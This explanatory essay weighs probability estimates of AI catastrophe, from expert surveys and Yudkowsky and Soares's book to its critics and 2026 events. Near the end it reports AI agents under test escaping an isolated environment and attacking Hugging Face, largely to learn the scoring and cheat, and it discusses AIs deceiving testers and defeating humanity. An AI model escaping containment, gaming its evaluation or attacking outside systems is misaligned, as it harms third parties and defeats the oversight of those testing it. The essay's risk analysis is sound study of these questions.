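The next wave covered benefits instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that include a ten-year increase in life expectancy. An expert can expect great benefits from rapid progress and still think it has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, so her enthusiasm about AI is weak evidence that she thinks it is safe.

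A minister who wants a single figure for the risk of catastrophe needs to know how likely each scenario is. The panel's first report seemed to provide this, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which would leave 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be between 3.8% and 7.8%.

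Critics pointed out that the 23% and 28% were answers to a question about what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not probabilities that the scenario would occur. Someone who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even though she expects most to choose something else. Someone who sees a 60% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 40% chance that nobody does, might answer 60%, her average expectation, or 100%, the most likely result. The institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel.

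A second criticism was that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and household robots would make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Panelists who expected less had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. One of the panel's researchers replied that other respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The median expert's 2% is therefore a forecast for a world in which AI keeps improving, and the panel did not ask how much lower it would be if progress stopped.

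## Near-certain AI doom and its critics

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance, even assuming rapid AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are nearly certain of something far worse. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making advanced AI safe, and Soares is its president. Several of the book's critics also worry that AI could destroy humanity, so their doubts don't come from unfamiliarity with the idea.

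### What the book claims

The title is a conditional statement. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, summarizes the thesis as the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task) with modern methods, everyone will die. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares consider this "an easy call", but they don't think it is easy to predict whether humanity will build a superintelligence soon. They want governments to stop work on superintelligence until researchers have better methods.

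People usually quote probabilities of doom without saying that they depend on someone building a superintelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, lists Yudkowsky's probability of doom as above 95%. Suppose a reader is 98% sure of the book's thesis but sees a 30% chance that governments will stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Ignoring other dangers, her overall probability of disaster is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69%. She agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about the technology, and her overall estimate is lower only because she thinks governments might intervene.

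Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern AI will end up with goals its developers didn't intend, because developers don't write those goals but adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who invented birth control. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any such goal would do better without humans, who could interfere with it and who use resources it could use. It would be able to kill everyone, and if the first attempt to make it safe failed, nobody would survive to try again.

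Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of doom because they think almost every goal an AI might have leads to humanity's defeat. A beginner who plays the best chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing, and they think humanity's defeat is about as predictable. An outcome can be more certain than the path to it, but their forecast depends heavily on two premises, that almost every goal a trained AI might have is deadly and that humanity gets only one attempt.

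### Where informed opinion lies

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

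*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents, 1,321 of whom answered the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people who came to a Harvard event about AI risk answered an adapted version of the question. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields also gave their estimates, for the period up to 2100.

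| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The people who chose to attend an event about AI risk were the most worried, so the table's results partly reflect who attended. The researchers' survey has a similar weakness, because AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and only about 10% replied. The survey also probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. In another study, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern, but a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

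The researchers' estimates are not conditional on superintelligence arriving, but this explains little of the gap between them and Yudkowsky. A researcher who gives disaster a 10% chance overall, and superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving, gives disaster at most a 20% chance if superintelligence does arrive. In the latest survey, the median researcher gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, so many probably give superintelligence more than a 50% chance.

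Individual estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at below 0.01%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least 10 million, or 70 decibans. In decibans, that is more than twice the gap between the dam specialist and her critics. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, is at 20%.

Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% across 241 models from 33 developers, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were trained on much of the same human writing, which probably includes earlier estimates of AI risk, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had studied the question separately.

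### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote an essay suggesting that humanity could hope only to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, responded by reviewing Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time, but that Yudkowsky's arguments still deserved to be read.

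He considered two of his six examples fairly clear. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected that between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, his own small team would create an AI that surpassed humans.

Garfinkel called most of the other examples disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that would rewrite itself and quickly become superintelligent. He thought it at least plausible that the world economy could then grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson gave more weight to data and computing power, which have since been central to AI progress. Yudkowsky, however, says he has proved more right than Hanson. Yudkowsky recalls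 putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, which Garfinkel thinks was far higher than the arguments of the time could justify.

Garfinkel described his examples as "cherry-picked" and said a complete review would make a better impression. He later explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind after reading old essays and discussions. He had wanted to present them as the beliefs that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but wasn't sure he could defend that. He also admitted that he had done little to weigh the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject, and said he might remove an example about the mathematics of rational choice. He stood by the nanotechnology example because it closely resembles the present forecast.

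One commenter replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records have made no big claims. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky and other contrarians, but it doesn't make their probabilities reliable.

Garfinkel chose the examples because they reflect badly on Yudkowsky, so they should move a reader only moderately. Suppose a critic could find examples like these for 90% of people who make unsound arguments for disaster and for 50% of those who make sound ones. Finding them would then divide the odds that the argument is sound by 1.8. A reader who can't judge the argument might start by giving it a 50% chance of being sound. She might put the chance of doom at 95% if the argument is sound and at the researchers' 10% if it isn't, which gives 53% overall. Garfinkel's examples would lower this to 40%. A reader who has checked the argument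 step by step should move less, because she relies less on Yudkowsky's judgment.

### A conclusion that survived a change of technology

In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book, the writer Clara Collier objects that Yudkowsky has changed his argument but kept his conclusion. Her objection doesn't depend on failed predictions. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and he argued that its values would change suddenly and radically as it rewrote itself into a superintelligence. Modern AI works quite differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that it will have alien values because developers grow it instead of writing it. Collier calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because they use facts about present systems when these help and retreat to pure theory when they don't.

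In terms of probability, Collier's complaint is that if Yudkowsky would have been 95% sure of doom whether developers wrote AI by hand or grew it, then learning that they grow it can't be evidence for doom. Collier expects him to reply that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however it is built. That reply is consistent, but it means his confidence rests mostly on a theory he developed before modern AI existed.

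Collier also questions the claim that humanity gets only one attempt. She thinks this claim requires a "fast takeoff", in which AI jumps abruptly from below human ability to far above it, and says the book gives this idea two sentences in the introduction. If AI improves gradually, researchers can make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, and Harms says the same.

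Whether near-certainty of doom is justified depends heavily on how many attempts people get to make a powerful AI safe. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of working. With one attempt, the chance of failure is 80%. With five independent attempts, if people can survive the failures, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Earlier attempts on weaker systems might teach researchers nothing useful about a superintelligence, in which case only the last attempt counts. But if there is an even chance that the lessons carry over, the overall chance of failure is about 56%. Collier accepts that the techniques that keep today's chatbots polite may not work on much more capable systems. To be nearly certain of doom, a forecaster has to be nearly certain that those techniques will fail and that nothing people learn along the way will help.

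### Five ways to avoid disaster

Two other reviewers put numbers on their disagreement. The philosopher Will MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gives 1% to 40% as an example of what he means. He thinks people should pursue many partial solutions at once, including ways to slow AI's improvement of itself. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose review Harms answers at length, puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity at 2.6%. (An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what people want.)

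He gets this figure from five things that could prevent the disaster. Each probability assumes that everything above it in the table has failed.

| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI that pursues goals | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe | 70% |
| Researchers find better methods that make it safe | 70% |
| An AI's failed attempt at something terrible makes people shut AI down | 60% |
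| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Disaster happens only if all five fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He doesn't find this comforting. He points out that at that probability, AI is more likely than a car crash to kill the average reader, and he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the world should do much more about the risk.

The small result depends on the three middle rows. Lowering both 70% figures to 30% would raise the chance of disaster to 14%. Lowering the 60% figure to 20% as well would raise it to 28%. For the chance of disaster to reach 95%, each of the five safeguards would need about a 99% chance of failing.

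Much of the gap between the two sides comes from multiplying probabilities. If disaster requires six steps, and a person gives each one an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.8⁶, or 26%. At 95% a step, the total is 74%. Two people with these estimates who discussed only one step might think they nearly agreed, since both consider it likely and their odds differ by a factor of less than five. Over all six steps, they disagree about whether humanity will probably survive. Even the more pessimistic of them is much less certain than Yudkowsky, who would need to give each step more than 99% to be 95% sure of disaster.

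### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this method of multiplying stages often misleads people, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. As Harms summarises it, people don't sufficiently raise their probabilities for later stages after supposing the earlier ones happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any outcome look unlikely.

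In a well-known example from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him roughly a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong, but the calculation had a weakness. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

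The same problem could affect the two rows of the table about making AI safe. Suppose there is a 60% chance that making AI safe is easy, in which case ordinary training and the better methods would each work 95% of the time. If it is hard, each would work only 30% of the time. Overall, each has a 69% chance of working. If they were independent, both would fail about 10% of the time. But if ordinary training fails, making AI safe is probably hard, and the chance that the better methods work drops to 36%. Both therefore fail about 20% of the time. Using 36% in place of his second 70% would raise the blogger's estimate from 2.6% to 5.5%.

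He replies that his figures already assume that the earlier safeguards have failed. If so, he has avoided this mistake, and Harms has to show that 70% is too high for a world where ordinary training didn't work. Harms doubts that anyone avoids the error just by intending to. He particularly objects to estimating each stage from the "outside view", a general sense of how uncertain such things are. He imagines someone who guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, including 2093, about which nobody knows much. Over a century, this vague optimism adds up to a 63% chance of extinction, so splitting an outcome into stages can exaggerate danger as easily as hide it.

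Harms also thinks the five rows leave out some routes to disaster. People could use a perfectly obedient AI to make a biological weapon, a single rogue AI could hold humanity hostage, or people could gradually hand over all their power to stay competitive. Elsewhere, though, the blogger gives about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in ways other than misalignment. Adding this to his 2.6% gives about 10%.

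This affects one of Harms's main replies, that 2.6% is also an extreme forecast and well below the average expert's. The AI Impacts question covers any way that AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The blogger's comparable answer is therefore about 10%, the same as the median researcher's but below the mean of 18.3%.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction. People live in scattered places, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so something else would have to kill the survivors. Including this as the last stage of an estimate lowers the probability of extinction through collapse. But extinction could also happen without a separate collapse, and this stage doesn't affect the probability of that, or of humanity surviving but permanently losing control.

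### When safety seems to have only one route

A pessimist can make the opposite error by listing everything that has to go right. Suppose a plan for safe superintelligence needs six things to succeed, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones do. The plan then has a 26% chance of working, so someone who thinks it is the only way to avoid disaster will put the chance of disaster at 74%.

If there were three independent plans like this, and any one of them would be enough, the chance that all three fail would be 0.74³, or about 40%. But real plans usually share some obstacles. For example, an AI that can deceive its testers might defeat both better training and closer monitoring. The chance that all three fail should therefore be between 40% and 74%, depending on how much their obstacles overlap.

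Yudkowsky and Soares recognise one other route to safety, in which governments stop anyone from building a superintelligence. According to Collier, they want this ban enforced so strictly that nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They are nearly certain of doom only if governments fail to prevent superintelligence, so their argument doesn't cover the first row of the blogger's table, but the other four rows are still in dispute.

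A forecaster can check for both errors by estimating the chances of disaster and survival separately. If she lists six steps to each and gives every step 80%, both come out at 26%. The two should add up to 100%, so she has left out routes that account for the remaining 48%, and she can't work out from these figures which of those routes lead to disaster and which to survival.

### How much the critics' dissent is worth

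Harms thinks it is a mistake to criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for being overconfident, because whether they are rational has no bearing on their thesis about what superintelligence would do. He accepts that most readers shouldn't come away from one short introductory book as pessimistic as its authors, whose confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. This concession means that critics who have only read the book are right to stay well below 95%, unless they have other reasons for pessimism.

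Yudkowsky and Soares's failure to find a way to make superintelligence safe is weak evidence that modern methods can't do it. Suppose a small group of researchers would certainly fail if the methods couldn't work, and would have a 70% chance of failing for twenty years if they could. The failure then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, enough to raise a credence from 50% to 59%. Particular attempts may have failed in ways that provide stronger evidence. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares can describe those attempts, and critics can weigh them directly.

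Another possible reply is that the critics disagree among themselves. Collier doubts the sudden jump in ability, while Bentham's Bulldog mostly expects training to work. This could mean that each premise of the book has wide support. Suppose an argument has five premises, and each of five critics rejects a different one. Each premise then has the support of four critics, but no critic accepts the conclusion. If a reader therefore gives each premise an 80% chance, and the premises are independent, the conclusion has a probability of about 33%, which is far above 2.6% but far below 95%.

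Many critics haven't studied the case, which makes their dissent weaker evidence. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap between the researchers' 10% and the 25% given by the summit attendees, most of whom must know the argument well. But it can't explain why the median attendee gives 25% rather than 95%. If anything, people who choose to work on preventing AI disasters are likely to find the arguments for expecting them more convincing than others would.

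If Yudkowsky and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog each gave the other a one-in-five chance of being right, Yudkowsky's estimate would fall from 95% to 77% and the blogger's would rise from 2.6% to 21%. A little doubt therefore moves low forecasts as much as high ones, which is why the blogger is uneasy about being so far from thoughtful people with much higher estimates. He considers an estimate near 30% reasonable but doesn't adopt it. He also gives some weight to superforecasters' very low figures and to the long record of failed extinction forecasts.

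### Predictable changes of mind

In an essay written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a way to test a credence without knowing whether it is correct. The test uses the same principle as the search for cruxes, that a rational person's credence already equals the average of the credences she expects to have later. Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI each time a better system appeared. Since they had expected better systems, they should have been more worried beforehand.

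He made the same mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. This implied that if such systems arrived, he would put the chance of disaster at only about 8%. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be more frightened than that. If he had expected to put the chance at 20% in that situation, his original estimate should have been at least 13%.

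The principle also limits how likely people should think they are to change their minds by a large amount. Carlsmith notes that people should see at most a 1-in-x chance that their credence will ever be x times as high as it is now. If someone at 5% thought she had a 60% chance of later reaching 10%, the average of her future credences would be at least 0.6 × 10%, or 6%, so she should already be above 5%.

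The same limit applies to the probability of survival when a forecaster is nearly certain of doom. If she puts doom at 95%, survival has a 5% chance, so she can give herself at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 50%. At 99%, the most she can give is 2%. If she expects to move toward her critics later, she should move part of the way now. Suppose she is at 95% but admits there is a 30% chance that ten years of well-behaved AI would bring her down to 20%. Even if she would otherwise become certain of doom, her credence now shouldn't exceed 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 100%, or 76%.

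This applies only to changes she thinks evidence would justify. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane. She has no reason to raise her estimate before boarding. Likewise, a forecaster who expects to give in to her critics because she is tired of arguing shouldn't lower her credence in advance.

A forecaster can also know which way her credence will probably move without having made a mistake. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts survey, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She will probably see no sign, and her risk will then rise to 10%. The 20% chance of seeing the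 sign, which would reduce her risk to zero, balances the likely rise.

Some of the recent rise in concern about AI could be of this kind. A researcher who thought superintelligence was 50% likely to arrive, and 10% likely to cause disaster if it did, would have put the overall chance of disaster at 5%. As she became sure it was coming, her estimate would have risen to 10%, as the median in the AI Impacts survey did between 2023 and 2024. But she shouldn't go above 10% without learning something about how dangerous superintelligence is.

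Carlsmith also criticises people who let events raise their fear but never lower it. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of doom and thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI will do something alarming next year. If an alarming event would raise her credence to 93%, a year without one has to lower it to 78%. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions, so a quiet year would mean little. In that case, an alarming year can't raise their credence much either.

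### The alarms of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* (2026), an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports from an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to discover how the test scored them so that they could cheat. Two months later, a Bloomberg article relayed by Insider.gr said that "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but that such incidents had brought them back into the debate. It answered "probably not" to the question of whether AI will kill everyone, but called the odds worryingly high.

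In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This was his personal view, and he considers the risk from present models low, according to the Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'*. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable but that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

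*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A year earlier, *The AI Risk Spectrum* had listed Christiano at 46% and Hinton at 10–20%. Their September statements may therefore reflect a belief that the danger is closer more than a belief that it is greater overall.

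The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that the interviewees aren't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to accept. Even in this selection, Irving's and Nanda's figures are far from near-certainty.

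A broader but very small poll found less pessimism. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October. About 49% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, and about 10% expected it to be extremely bad.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of the book's argument, because it shows that AI agents can pursue a goal in ways that their developers neither wanted nor noticed in time. But the agents were mostly trying to get a better score on a test, which isn't evidence that they would seek power for its own sake or kill people to get it. Suppose an attack like this was 90% likely if ordinary training will fail to make superintelligence safe, and 50% likely if it will succeed, since developers can be careless either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8. This evidence would raise Bentham's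 Bulldog's estimate that ordinary training will fail from 30% to 44%, and his estimate of disaster from 2.6% to 3.8%. Someone already 99% sure that ordinary training will fail would move only to 99.4%. Both would multiply their odds of failure by 1.8, so they would remain equally far apart in log-odds.

The response to the July attack is evidence about a different row of the table, the 60% chance that a near miss would make people shut dangerous AI down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thinks this is too little, because either company could stop on its own. The attack was much less serious than the near miss the blogger had in mind, which was an attempt at something terrible, so a weak response to it doesn't prove that people would ignore a worse one. But if the blogger lowered his 60% to 40% because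 of that response, his estimate of disaster would rise again, to 5.6%.
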